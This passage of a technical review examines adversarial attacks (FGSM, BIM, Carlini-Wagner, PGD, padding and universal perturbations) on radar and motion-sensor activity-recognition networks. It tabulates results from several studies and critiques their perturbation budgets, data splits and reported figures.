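Yang, Zhao and Yan then ran untargeted white-box attacks with FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner. They set a separate perturbation limit ε for each state, in the raw units of the sensor's analogue-to-digital converter. The table gives these limits, the standard deviation σ of the undisturbed signal, and the share of windows the network labelled correctly. The decibel column is 20 log₁₀(σ/ε), which compares the signal's variation around its average with the perturbation limit.

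| State | σ | ε | Perturbation SNR | No attack | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 4.76 | 1.70 | 8.9 dB | 97.3% | 39.2% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Walking in room | 12.56 | 4.23 | 9.5 dB | 87.2% | 43.8% | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Turning on bed | 166.42 | 25.43 | 16.3 dB | 91.0% | 69.6% | 56.0% | 41.8% |
| Lying on bed | 42.57 | 1.70 | 28.0 dB | 93.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% | 68.8% |

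The decibel figures are exact for FGSM and give the strongest possible perturbation for BIM. They don't apply to Carlini-Wagner, because the study doesn't report how large those perturbations were. It also omits BIM's step size and number of steps.

Average accuracy over the four states fell from 92% to 56% under FGSM and to 42% under each of the other two attacks. The largest drop, 86 percentage points, was for "no vital signs" under BIM, but that state also had the largest budget relative to its signal. Under both FGSM and BIM, accuracy rises in the order of the decibel column, so much of the difference between the states may come from the choice of ε. Four states are too few to be sure, and a fair comparison would give every state the same budget in decibels.

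The result also depends on whether the signal's power includes the constant level of the raw readings, which is around 1,600 and carries no information about the patient. Including it would raise the signal-to-perturbation ratio for the empty-room recordings from 8.9 dB to about 59 dB. The study doesn't mention whether the software subtracts this level before the data reach the network.

Yang, Zhao and Yan observe that the signals had nearly the same standard deviation before and after the attacks. This is a weak test of whether a perturbation is small, because at 8.9 dB a perturbation unrelated to the signal would raise the standard deviation by only 6%, even though it would have an eighth of the signal's power.

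In one example, the Carlini-Wagner attack made the network classify an empty-room recording as "lying on bed". A real recording of someone lying on the bed swings with each breath and has a σ of about 43, but the attacked empty-room signals still had a σ below 5. The network therefore detected a person in bed from signals that varied far less than they normally would with breathing.

The study reports accuracy under attack only for single windows, not for the vote over a whole trial. If the errors under BIM were spread evenly over the trials, the vote would still be right for most trials with a person lying or turning on the bed, but wrong for nearly every trial with an empty room.

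### A radar that recognises gestures

Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, tested a much richer input and several kinds of attacker. Imec, a Belgian research centre, recorded their data from nine people with a 77 GHz FMCW radar. The set contains 2,347 examples of six gestures: drumming, shaking, swiping left, swiping right, thumb up and thumb down.

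The radar produces about 15 range-Doppler frames a second, each an image with distance on one axis and speed on the other. The networks take 50 frames, or about 3.3 seconds, as input. Each frame has 80 × 126 points, so an input contains 504,000 numbers, about three times as many as an NTU-Fi recording with all 500 packets. The software cuts longer gestures to their middle 50 frames and pads shorter ones with copies of a single frame, the median of all frames in the data set.

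Ozbulak and colleagues split the data by person in two ways. The first split's training set has 1,050 gestures from persons 2, 6, 8 and 9, and the second's has 1,297 from persons 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. No one is in both training sets, so a network trained on one split can serve as the substitute model for an attacker who has never seen the target's training data. The test gestures came from persons 3, 4 and 5 for the first split and persons 2 and 9 for the second. By imec's counts, these test sets contain 725 and 646 gestures. The paper gives 572 and 404, which are the sizes of the validation sets.

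They trained three kinds of network. The smallest was a 3D-CNN with about 650,000 weights, whose filters slide across time as well as across each frame. The second was a version of the image network ResNeXt with 8.1 million weights. The third, a CNN-LSTM with 17.8 million weights, extracts features from each frame and passes them to a recurrent layer. Their average test accuracies were 74%, 72% and 67%, respectively.

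These figures are low partly because the networks had to recognise gestures from people they had not been trained on. *Driving Activity Recognition Using UWB Radar and Deep Neural Networks* (Brishtel, Krauss and colleagues, 2023) cites a radar study whose accuracy fell from 99.6% to 66% when the researchers tested on people they had left out of training.

### Four levels of knowledge

Every attack in the gesture study was targeted. The four threat models differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box model, the attacker has the trained network. The other three are transfer attacks:

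- In B:1, the attacker knows the architecture but trains the substitute on other people's gestures.
- In B:2, the attacker has the training data but uses a different architecture.
- In B:3, the attacker has neither, only similar data and a similar kind of network.

Ozbulak and colleagues gave the attacker one second per gesture, assuming the frames go straight from the radar to the network. On one graphics card, that was enough for about 200 steps of BIM or 72 of Carlini-Wagner against the 3D-CNN. BIM's step size was 0.0015, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. All pixel values had to stay between 0.31 and 0.83, the lowest and highest in the data, and match one of 256 grey levels.

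The study reports the median Euclidean length of the successful perturbations rather than a fixed budget. Converting this to decibels requires the Euclidean length of the recordings, which the paper omits. The limits on the recorded values put that length between 220, if all 504,000 numbers were 0.31, and 589, if all were 0.83. The decibel value of each perturbation can therefore only be narrowed to a range about 8.5 dB wide.

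| Threat model | Substitute → target | BIM success | BIM length | BIM perturbation SNR | Carlini-Wagner success | Carlini-Wagner length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 3D-CNN | 100% | 0.79 | 49–57 dB | 97% | 0.50 |
| White-box | ResNeXt | 100% | 0.19 | 61–70 dB | 99% | 0.17 |
| B:1 | 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN | 79% | 2.27 | 40–48 dB | 54% | 0.72 |
| B:1 | ResNeXt → ResNeXt | 35% | 0.24 | 59–68 dB | 31% | 0.20 |
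| B:2 | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 35% | 2.24 | 40–48 dB | 30% | 0.92 |
| B:2 | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 28% | 0.24 | 59–68 dB | 27% | 0.22 |
| B:3 | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 30% | 3.12 | 37–46 dB | 21% | 0.87 |
| B:3 | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 19% | 0.22 | 60–69 dB | 18% | 0.21 |

An attacker with full knowledge almost always got the chosen label, while one who knew neither the data nor the architecture succeeded in 18 to 30% of attempts. Some of those successes may not be due to the attack, because the 3D-CNN mislabels about 26% of undisturbed test gestures. If its errors are spread evenly, it gives each wrong label to about 5% of undisturbed gestures. The study doesn't report whether it excluded such cases.

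Examples computed on the 3D-CNN transferred better than those computed on ResNeXt, but their perturbations were also much larger. In B:1, the median BIM perturbation was more than nine times as long for the 3D-CNN as for ResNeXt, a difference of almost 20 dB. The success rates of 79% and 35% therefore don't show which architecture resists transfer better. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute ResNeXt's lower rates to the time limit, because ResNeXt is slower to compute.

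The time limit also limited Carlini-Wagner, which found smaller perturbations than BIM in every row of the table but succeeded less often. Given a minute per gesture, it might succeed more often than BIM.

The recurrent layer did not protect the CNN-LSTM. White-box BIM fooled the network every time, with a median perturbation length of 0.26, and BIM examples made on the other two networks fooled it in 24 to 38% of cases. Examples made on the CNN-LSTM fooled another CNN-LSTM, trained on other people's data, in only 13% of cases, but the network is so slow that the attacker could take few steps in one second.

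### How small the gesture perturbations were

As with the motion sensor, the decibel figures include a constant level that carries no information, because no value is below 0.31. The study doesn't report the standard deviation of the frames, but it can't be above 0.26 because all the values are between 0.31 and 0.83. Relative to the variation in the signal, the white-box BIM perturbation for the 3D-CNN was therefore at 47 dB at most. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the figure would be 33 dB.

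The reported lengths are also hard to reconcile with the method. A single BIM step of 0.0015 on all 504,000 numbers has length 1.06, which is already more than the 0.79 and 0.19 in the white-box rows. Rounding to grey levels may explain part of this, because it erases any change smaller than half a level. The published lengths may also be sums over the frames rather than Euclidean lengths. In their supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues divide a length of 3.45 by 30 frames to get 0.115 per frame. That is correct for a sum, but a Euclidean length of 3.45 spread evenly over 30 frames would give 0.63 per frame. If the published lengths are sums, the true perturbations were up to 17 dB weaker than the table shows.

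Even exact lengths would not be enough to convert these budgets to radio power. Vandersmissen, Knudde and colleagues used a 77 GHz radar in an earlier study, *Indoor Person Identification Using a Low-Power FMCW Radar*, and converted the strength of each echo to decibels before building the images. If the gesture frames were processed the same way, converting their grey levels to echo power would require the decibel range from black to white, which the gesture study doesn't give.

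The gesture attacks still seem to have needed much smaller perturbations than the motion sensor attacks, although they had the harder task of producing a chosen label. The radar's larger input may be one reason. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, a computed perturbation has an advantage over random noise of a factor of 16 for the motion sensor's 256 numbers and 710 for the radar's 504,000, a difference of 33 dB. The networks, data and attack settings also differed, so comparing the two studies can't confirm that explanation.

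### Changing only the filler frames

The one-second limit doesn't matter to an attacker who has prepared a perturbation in advance. A universal perturbation would work, but Ozbulak and colleagues tried a padding attack more specific to their data, which changes only the filler frames that follow the gesture.

The attacker begins with a sequence M of 50 ordinary filler frames. If a gesture lasts 20 frames, frames 21 to 50 of M take the place of its filler. The attacker then changes M in small steps that raise the network's score g_c for the chosen label c:

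$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \alpha \, (\nabla g_c \odot K)$$

Here α is the step size, and K is a mask that allows changes only in the three frames that have so far changed least from the original filler. Without the mask, the changes were concentrated in a few frames and did not reliably produce the chosen label. Once M is finished, the attacker can reuse it on other gestures without further computation.

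| Threat model | Substitute → target | Padding success | Length | BIM success, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 3D-CNN | 84% | 3.34 | 100% |
| White-box | ResNeXt | 74% | 3.07 | 100% |
| B:1 | 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN | 68% | 3.47 | 79% |
| B:1 | ResNeXt → ResNeXt | 51% | 4.19 | 35% |
| B:2 | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 48% | 5.19 | 35% |
| B:2 | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 28% | 5.56 | 28% |
| B:3 | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 41% | 4.67 | 30% |
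| B:3 | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 25% | 5.47 | 19% |

By the same conversion as before, these perturbations were between 32 and 46 dB. The padding attack was less successful than BIM when the attacker had the trained network. It was more successful in four of the six black-box rows, but used more power in all six. When the attack was transferred from one ResNeXt network to another, its median perturbation was 17 times as long as BIM's, or about 25 dB stronger. The higher success rate therefore doesn't show that padding is a better place to attack. The largest change to any single value was still only about three grey levels.

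Short gestures are more vulnerable because they leave more filler. The study doesn't give success rates for each gesture, but imec's average durations show how much room the attacker has at 15 frames a second:

| Gesture | Average duration | Gesture frames | Filler frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiping left | 1.60 s | 24 | 26 |
| Swiping right | 1.71 s | 26 | 24 |
| Thumb up | 1.85 s | 28 | 22 |
| Thumb down | 2.06 s | 31 | 19 |
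| Drumming | 2.92 s | 44 | 6 |
| Shaking | 3.03 s | 45 | 5 |

For an average swipe to the left, more than half of the input is filler, and the attacker can change about 262,000 numbers. An average shake leaves only about 50,000 to change, and the attacker has to outweigh nearly twice as many frames of real movement. Some recordings fill all 50 frames, so the attacker can't change anything. Drumming and shaking vary widely in length, and if their durations follow a normal distribution, about a third of the recordings of these two gestures are that long. That would be around 11% of the whole data set, which would account for much of the gap between the white-box success rates and 100%.

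The attack exploits how the software fills its input more than any property of radar. A recogniser that always took the latest 50 frames from the radar would have no artificial filler. The correct contents of filler frames are already known, so a recogniser that uses them could overwrite them just before classification. An attacker would then have to interfere after that step.

### Where the perturbation falls

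Ozbulak and colleagues also noticed that the Carlini-Wagner attack perturbed the frames with the gesture much more than the filler frames at the end. They suspected that it was concentrating on the frames that most affected the network's prediction, and tested this in two ways.

The researchers first replaced one frame at a time with the filler frame and measured how much the score for the correct label changed. The frames with the largest effect tended to be the ones that the Carlini-Wagner attack had changed most. They then compared these effects with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a deeper layer of the network to produce a heatmap of the areas that support a label. The heatmap's average brightness varied over the 50 frames in much the same way as the effect of replacing each frame.

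Ozbulak and colleagues call both correlations strong, but the replacement test guarantees some correlation. Replacing a filler frame with an identical one changes nothing, so filler frames always have zero importance. Any measure that is high during the gesture and low afterwards will correlate with importance, even if it doesn't identify which gesture frames matter most. A stricter test would leave out the filler and compare only the gesture frames. The paper plots the curves without giving a correlation coefficient for either case.

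Grad-CAM and the attack both follow gradients of the network's scores, which makes their agreement less surprising. The comparison covers only Carlini-Wagner examples that also fooled a second 3D-CNN. Because it is made frame by frame, it can't show whether the perturbation falls on the distances and speeds at which the hand was moving.

The padding attack shows that a frame can have no importance by this measure and still give an attacker control over the label, though attacking through the padding takes a stronger perturbation. Against the white-box 3D-CNN, the median padding perturbation was 6.7 times as large as Carlini-Wagner's, or 16.5 dB stronger, and against ResNeXt it was 25 dB stronger. A defender who used Grad-CAM to choose which frames to check for tampering would probably find the Carlini-Wagner changes and miss those in the padding.

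## Training choices on a small radar data set

Czerkawski and colleagues kept one white-box attack and varied how they trained the networks and presented the radar data, whereas the gesture study mainly varied what the attacker knew. They used 1,752 recordings from *Radar signatures of human activities*, an open data set that Fioranelli, Shah and colleagues (2019) made at the University of Glasgow.

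Czerkawski and colleagues used half of the recordings for training, a quarter for choosing the best version of each network, and a quarter (438) for testing. Each part had the same mix of activities, but they don't mention keeping all of a person's recordings in the same part. *Data Sheet for Project for radar in assisted living*, by Le Kernec, Akaydin and colleagues, says that each participant was asked to perform every activity three times. If the split ignored who was in each recording, there was about a 75% chance that the training data for a given test recording included the same person doing the same activity. Accuracy would probably be lower on people who weren't in the training data.

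### Four ways to train two networks

Czerkawski and colleagues refer to six training settings but describe four, which they applied to two convolutional networks, a larger Model A and a smaller Model B:

- Standard training uses the recordings as they are.
- Adversarial training adds PGD examples.
- Temporal augmentation adds copies shifted in time.
- The combined setting uses both PGD examples and shifted copies.

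They also added Gaussian noise with the same power as the signal (0 dB) to the network input to discourage the networks from memorising details.

The attack was untargeted PGD with 20 steps, and it could change each input number by at most 0.1. Of the paper's two versions, only the 2024 one gives these settings, and neither it nor the 2022 one gives the scale of the inputs. If the inputs had a mean square of 1, the budget was 20 dB.

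The shift test stretched each spectrogram to 148 columns, took 128-column windows at starting points from 0 to 20, and counted the result for the worst starting point.

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Standard | 86% | 0% | 76% |
| Model A | Adversarial | 79% | 20% | 58% |
| Model A | Temporal augmentation | 91% | 4% | 84% |
| Model A | Combined | 90% | 32% | 81% |
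| Model B | Standard | 89% | 0% | 77% |
| Model B | Adversarial | 84% | 40% | 78% |
| Model B | Temporal augmentation | 78% | 0% | 70% |
| Model B | Combined | 84% | 35% | 74% |

PGD made both standard networks mislabel essentially every test recording. Adversarial training helped, but under attack the best adversarially trained network still mislabelled more than half of the recordings it had previously labelled correctly. Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points, but combining it with temporal augmentation gave Model A higher clean accuracy than standard training did.

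Temporal augmentation improved Model A's results on both undisturbed and shifted recordings but worsened Model B's. Czerkawski and colleagues suggest that Model B is too small to learn the extra variety. With 438 test recordings, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. Czerkawski and colleagues also trained only one network per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

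They argue that the networks are vulnerable to both shifts and PGD because the networks learn features specific to the training data. The results in the table give little support for this shared explanation, because temporal augmentation barely helped against PGD, and adversarial training by itself cut Model A's accuracy on shifted recordings from 76% to 58%.

### How small the shifts were

Czerkawski and colleagues describe the shifts as a few milliseconds, with one column equal to about 4 ms, or 8 ms in some longer recordings. This is hard to reconcile with their processing. The radar sent one chirp per millisecond and the analysis window moved 16 samples at a time, so neighbouring columns were about 16 ms apart even before downsampling. If 148 columns cover a 10-second recording, each column spans 68 ms and the largest shift is 1.35 seconds. For a 5-second recording, the largest shift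 would be about 0.7 seconds.

A shift of that size could cut off the start of a movement. That would fit their finding that shifts in time changed the scores for walking and falling the most. They suspect that the networks recognise these activities by the moment the person starts to move.

Shifts along the speed axis did more damage. When Czerkawski and colleagues moved the spectrogram of someone picking up an object away from zero speed, both networks classified the movement as walking with high confidence. The networks had apparently learned to recognise walking more by its overall speed than by the pattern of limb movement, so they might fail to recognise walking on a treadmill.

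### Attacks computed on the other network

Czerkawski and colleagues also computed PGD examples on one network and tested them on the other. This test matches B:2 in the gesture study, except that any wrong label counted as a success.

Adversarial examples transferred between the two standard networks cut Model A's accuracy from 86% to 39% and Model B's from 89% to 41%. The same examples lowered the accuracy of the networks with combined training only from 90% to 86% and from 84% to 80%. However, an attacker can also adversarially train the substitute network used to generate the examples. Examples from the most effective substitutes reduced the combined networks' accuracy to 69% and 64%, still about twice their accuracy under the white-box attack. Combined training is therefore a much better defence against an attacker who can't see the network than the PGD column suggests.

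### The cadence-velocity diagram

A cadence-velocity diagram (CVD) shows how often each speed in a spectrogram recurs, rather than when it occurs. To compute one, the software applies a Fourier transform along time to the spectrogram's row for each speed and keeps the magnitude. The swinging legs of a walking person then appear as a peak at the step rate.

The CVD is insensitive to shifts because a shift changes only the phase of a Fourier transform. If a row S(t) with N columns moves by s columns and wraps around at the edge, its transform F(k) becomes

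$$F'(k) = e^{-2\pi j k s/N} F(k), \qquad |F'(k)| = |F(k)|$$

In the shift test, new columns enter at one edge and others leave at the opposite edge, so the CVD does change a little.

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A with CVD | Standard | 88% | 58% | 85% |
| Model A with CVD | Adversarial | 87% | 81% | 83% |
| Model A with CVD | Temporal augmentation | 88% | 54% | 85% |
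| Model A with CVD | Combined | 87% | 81% | 83% |
| Model B with CVD | Standard | 85% | 27% | 86% |
| Model B with CVD | Adversarial | 87% | 80% | 86% |
| Model B with CVD | Temporal augmentation | 87% | 62% | 83% |
| Model B with CVD | Combined | 88% | 81% | 86% |

Without special training, the CVD raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 58% for Model A and to 27% for Model B. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack reached about 80%, and no CVD network fell below 77% on transferred examples.

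Part of this gain may come from a weaker attack. Czerkawski and colleagues don't specify whether PGD changed the spectrogram before the transform or the CVD after it. An unnormalised Fourier transform over 128 columns multiplies the Euclidean norm of the data by √128, or 21 dB. If the limit of 0.1 applied to the values in such a CVD, the attacker's budget relative to the data was more than 20 dB smaller than in the spectrogram tests. The comparison is fair if PGD changed the spectrogram.

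### Ordinary corruptions

In *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested disturbances to radar recordings that could arise without an attacker. They argue that the complex processing inside a radar makes attacks on its data difficult, while noise and unusual movements are common. They used the Glasgow recordings and a second set, from a 77 GHz radar, of people floating, struggling and swimming three different strokes.

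Their nine corruptions fall into three groups:

- **Time:** a different window length for the Fourier transform, dropped frames, stretched or compressed movements, and blanked-out stretches.
- **Speed:** coarser resolution, shuffled neighbouring cells, and a rescaled speed axis, which imitates a person moving at another angle to the radar.
- **Intensity:** a stronger background, and white noise over the whole spectrogram.

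Each corruption has several levels of severity, some of which are unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues wanted walking speeds to stay between 1.0 and 1.6 metres per second, a 1.6-fold range, but their stretching factors run from 0.5 to 1.7, a 3.4-fold range.

The study compared five architectures: Conv1D-LSTM, which combines one-dimensional convolutions with a recurrent layer; CRNN, which does the same with two-dimensional convolutions; VGG-7, a shallow image network; ResNet-18, a deeper one; and ResNet-18 with CBAM, an attention module that learns to weight some parts of the image more than others. It also included ResNet-18 models trained with CVD inputs, with PGD examples, and with two kinds of augmentation. Image augmentation varies brightness, contrast, cropping and blur, while spectrogram augmentation warps time and masks strips of time or frequency.

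Their main measure is the corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of the ordinary ResNet-18, summed over the severity levels l of corruption i:

$$CE_i = \frac{\sum_l (1 - Acc_{i,l})}{\sum_l (1 - Acc^{\text{base}}_{i,l})}$$

A value of 0.5 means half as many errors as the ordinary ResNet-18, and 2 means twice as many. The last two columns of the table are for the indoor recordings.

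| Network | Clean accuracy, indoor / water | Mean corruption error, indoor / water | White noise | Dropped frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.8% / 88.7% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conv1D-LSTM | 94.5% / 80.3% | 1.29 / 1.22 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| CRNN | 94.5% / 82.5% | 1.06 / 1.11 | 0.43 | 1.16 |
| VGG-7 | 93.5% / 85.6% | 1.61 / 1.19 | 0.60 | 2.29 |
| ResNet-18, CBAM | 95.3% / 90.9% | 1.33 / 1.03 | 2.29 | 1.24 |
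| ResNet-18, CVD | 93.5% / 78.5% | 1.30 / 1.71 | 0.49 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 94.8% / 87.2% | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-18, image augmentation | 96.9% / 87.5% | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| ResNet-18, spectrogram augmentation | 95.8% / 90.9% | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-18, last three combined | 93.8% / 88.4% | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.22 |

The indoor accuracies are too close to rank the networks. They are consistent with a test set of 384 recordings, on which the ordinary ResNet-18 and the adversarially trained one would differ by four correct classifications. The corruption errors separate the networks much more clearly.

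Adversarial training reduced errors for every corruption except blanked-out stretches in the indoor recordings, where errors rose by 17%. It also lowered accuracy on clean data by 1.0 to 1.6 points. One reason for the gain may be that the ordinary ResNet-18 relied too much on the background. Heatmaps of the areas that drove its decisions showed that it sometimes recognised floating by the background instead of the swimmer. After the combined training, the network relied more on the movement.

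Indoors, the CVD halved errors from white noise and cut errors from a stronger background by 72%, but it roughly doubled errors from dropped frames. In the water, it made 3.3 times as many errors on stretched or compressed movements. Zhou and colleagues explain that the CVD suits repeated movements in complete recordings and works poorly on short pieces of continuous activity. By their figures, its accuracy and mean corruption error indoors were both worse than the ordinary ResNet-18's, although they conclude that it brings marginal gains there.

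### Noise tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly tested random noise. In *CBAM-Enhanced ResNet-18 for Noise-Resilient Radar-based Human Activity Recognition in Assisted Living*, Parveen, Khan and colleagues blurred spectrograms of six activities, added a weaker shifted copy to imitate reflections, and then added white noise. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 71.0% for ResNet-18 and from 98.1% to 75.9% with CBAM. Zhou and colleagues, however, had found that CBAM more than doubled the errors from white noise indoors. The new result is weak evidence against theirs, because the percentages fit a test set of 162 recordings, in which CBAM's lead under the strongest noise would be only eight recordings.

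Gao (2026), in *Represent Micro-Doppler Signature in Orders*, tested three recent radar networks on the harder task of identifying which of four people was walking behind a wall and whether that person carried a gun. When the SNR fell by 16 dB, accuracy on measured spectrograms dropped from 64–74% to 25–30%. This was little better than always naming the largest class, which the percentages imply would have scored 24.5%. Gao's alternative input describes the shape of each spectrum with a short list of polynomial coefficients. With this input, the same networks started at 64–72% and reached 40–52% at the highest noise level. As with the CVD, changing the input made a large difference without a new network.

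*RadSpecFusion* (2025) reports 71.4% accuracy at 10 dB SNR for a system with several radars, but that SNR, like the noise levels above, is not an attack budget. "Robust" can also mean accurate on new people, as in Hiam and Soleymani (2026), *Robust Continuous Human Activity Recognition Using Deep Learning and Distributed Radar Sensors*. They trained their network with masked spectrograms and randomly silenced radars, and it labelled nine activities with 87.56% accuracy on people absent from its training data.

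Recent work on deliberate attacks addresses related problems. In *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Yang and Yang (2026) computed transfer attacks on seven networks that identify people by their walk. In *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, Loupa (2025) reduced an activity classifier's accuracy to below 10% by manipulating the radio waveform.

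### Does resistance to noise predict resistance to attack?

Czerkawski and colleagues tested their networks under attack, and Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on noisy recordings, but neither group reported both. Comparing their results still gives a partial answer, because both groups used the Glasgow recordings and trained against PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 0.1, although the scaling of their inputs may differ.

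| Change from standard training | Errors under white noise, relative to ResNet-18 (indoor / water) | Accuracy under PGD (Model A / Model B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0% / 0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.37 / 0.56 | 20% / 40% |
| CVD input | 0.49 / 1.06 | 58% / 27% |
| Augmentation in time | 0.90 / 0.43 | 4% / 0% |

The augmentation row combines two methods. Zhou and colleagues warped and masked the spectrograms, while Czerkawski and colleagues only shifted them. In the water recordings, training with augmentation more than halved the errors from noise but did almost nothing against PGD.

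The first row is even more direct evidence. Czerkawski and colleagues added noise as strong as the signal to the inputs of their standard networks, yet PGD fooled the networks every time. PGD's perturbation was also weaker than that noise if the root mean square of the inputs was above 0.1.

Adversarial training improved resistance to both adversarial perturbations and random noise. Some carry-over to noise is expected, because a network that labels a recording correctly under every perturbation within a budget also does so under any random noise within that budget. Resistance to random noise does not guarantee resistance to adversarial perturbations, because random changes mostly cancel out. The guarantee for noise is too narrow to explain all of Zhou and colleagues' gains, since their noise was probably larger than the perturbations used in training.

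Averaging over many corruptions makes the prediction worse. Indoors, spectrogram augmentation and adversarial training had similar mean corruption errors (0.70 and 0.73), while the CVD had a higher error (1.30) than using no defense. Under PGD, augmentation in time left accuracy at 4% or less, while adversarial training and the CVD each raised it to at least 20%. A developer who chose a training method by its mean corruption error could therefore pick one that offers almost no protection against a white-box attacker.

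## Universal perturbations against millimetre-wave radar

An attacker with access to stored data can compute a new perturbation for each recording. That is impossible with a live radio signal, because the radar has already received every echo by the time the recording is complete. The attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation in advance and add the same pattern to every recording without seeing it first. The padding attack by Ozbulak and colleagues was also reusable, but it changed only the filler frames.

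Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, first showed that one barely visible pattern could make a network mislabel most natural photographs. The same pattern often worked on other networks too. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to millimetre-wave radar in *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition*, a book chapter that follows their 2023 INFOCOM paper of the same title. As its title indicates, the attack aims to use a single pattern to make the system give any activity the label the attacker chose.

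### One perturbation for many recordings

The attack trades the size of the perturbation against its success over many recordings. With the penalty from the Carlini-Wagner attack, an objective of this kind is

$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + \frac{c}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(\max_{k \neq t} Z_k(x_i+\delta) - Z_t(x_i+\delta),\ -\kappa\right)$$

where x₁ to x_N are the attacker's sample recordings and t is the chosen label. A larger c favours success, and a smaller c favours a small perturbation. The only difference from attacking one recording is the average over N, but it makes the task harder because two recordings may need opposite changes.

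The invented classifier from the DeepFool example shows the conflict. Its scores were 2x₁ + x₂ for "fall", 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 5 for "sit" and −x₁ + 5x₂ − 9 for "walk". Suppose the attacker wants both of these recordings labelled "sit":

| Recording | Fall | Sit | Walk | Shortest perturbation to "sit" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 4) | 10 | 9 | 8 | (0.67, 1.00) | 1.20 |
| B = (4, 6) | 14 | 15 | 17 | (0.33, −0.33) | 0.47 |

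Recording A needs a higher x₂ and recording B a lower one. Adding A's perturbation to B increases the lead of "walk" over "sit" from 2 to 3. The shortest perturbation that brings both recordings to the boundary of "sit" is (1.67, 1.00), with a length of 1.94. An attacker limited to a length of 1.5 could therefore fool the classifier on either recording separately, but not on both with the same perturbation.

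For any classifier, a perfect universal attack at a given budget can't succeed more often than a perfect attack computed for each recording. The decibel figure for a single perturbation also varies between recordings. The perturbation of length 1.94 is at 8.2 dB relative to A and 11.4 dB relative to B, because B is the longer input.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual way to compute a universal perturbation. The algorithm goes through the recordings one at a time, adds the current perturbation to each, and runs an ordinary attack to find what further change the recording needs. It then adds that change to the perturbation and shortens the result if it exceeds the budget.

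In the example, the algorithm starts with A and reaches (0.67, 1.00). Recording B then needs a further (0.50, −0.50), which gives (1.17, 0.50). With this perturbation, A is labelled "fall" again, so the algorithm has to go back to A. If the perturbation's length is not limited, each further pass halves the remaining distance to (1.67, 1.00).

An attacker who only wants wrong labels has an easier task. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) states the untargeted problem as two conditions on δ:

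$$\|\delta\|_p \leq \xi, \qquad P\left(C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)\right) \geq 1-\rho$$

Here C(x) is the classifier's label for x, ξ is the budget and ρ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. The study applied this to signals from an ultra-wideband radar, with a max-norm budget, and found the universal perturbations effective. However, it calculates success rates as one minus accuracy, so they also include recordings the classifier got wrong before the attack.

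### Voxels and heatmaps

Xie and colleagues attacked the two common types of millimetre-wave recogniser, which differ in how they present the radar data to the network.

A voxel-based recogniser starts from a point cloud, a list of the positions where the radar detected a reflection. *RadHAR* (Singh, Sandha and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known example. It divides the space in front of the radar into 10 × 32 × 32 boxes, called voxels, and records the points in each one. Each input covers sixty frames, or two seconds, and contains 614,400 numbers. A convolutional network with a recurrent layer identified five activities (boxing, jumping jacks, jumping, squats and walking) with 92% accuracy, and a purely recurrent network reached 90%.

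RadHAR has 12,097 training samples and 3,538 test samples. Each sample is a two-second window of 60 frames, and the window moves ten frames at a time, so neighbouring samples share 50 frames. The recordings last 71.6 minutes for training and 21.4 for testing, enough for only about 2,150 and 640 non-overlapping windows. An attacker who computes a universal perturbation from the training samples therefore has much less variety to work with than 12,097 non-overlapping samples would provide.

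A heatmap-based recogniser turns each repetition of an exercise into a picture. In the group's own data, released as *mmWave-based Activity Recognition Dataset*, two Fourier transforms first give a map of distance against speed for each frame. The software then combines the speeds at each distance, normalises them and places the frames side by side. The picture's horizontal axis is time, its vertical axis is distance and its colour is speed.

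The fitness part of the data covers 14 exercises, including squats, push-ups, lunges and burpees. A Texas Instruments AWR1642 radar recorded them at 77 to 81 GHz, with 100 frames a second and 17 chirps per frame. Only two participants performed the exercises, two metres from the radar in a 5 by 3 metre lab. A later release, *mmWave-based Fitness Activity Recognition Dataset* (2023), covers the same 14 exercises and also has two participants.

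These conditions favour a universal perturbation because everyone is at the same distance from the radar. The body always appears at about the same height in the picture, so a fixed pattern overlaps it in the same place. If the attack was tested only on recordings like these, its success is weak evidence that it would work on new people or at other positions in the room.

### Success with and without the trained network

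The INFOCOM paper reports an average success rate of over 90% for targeted attacks on two recognisers designed for fitness tracking, which is high for one fixed pattern. In Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's tests, universal perturbations at 10 dB succeeded on about 45% of WiFi activity recordings, though the attacks, data and budgets were different.

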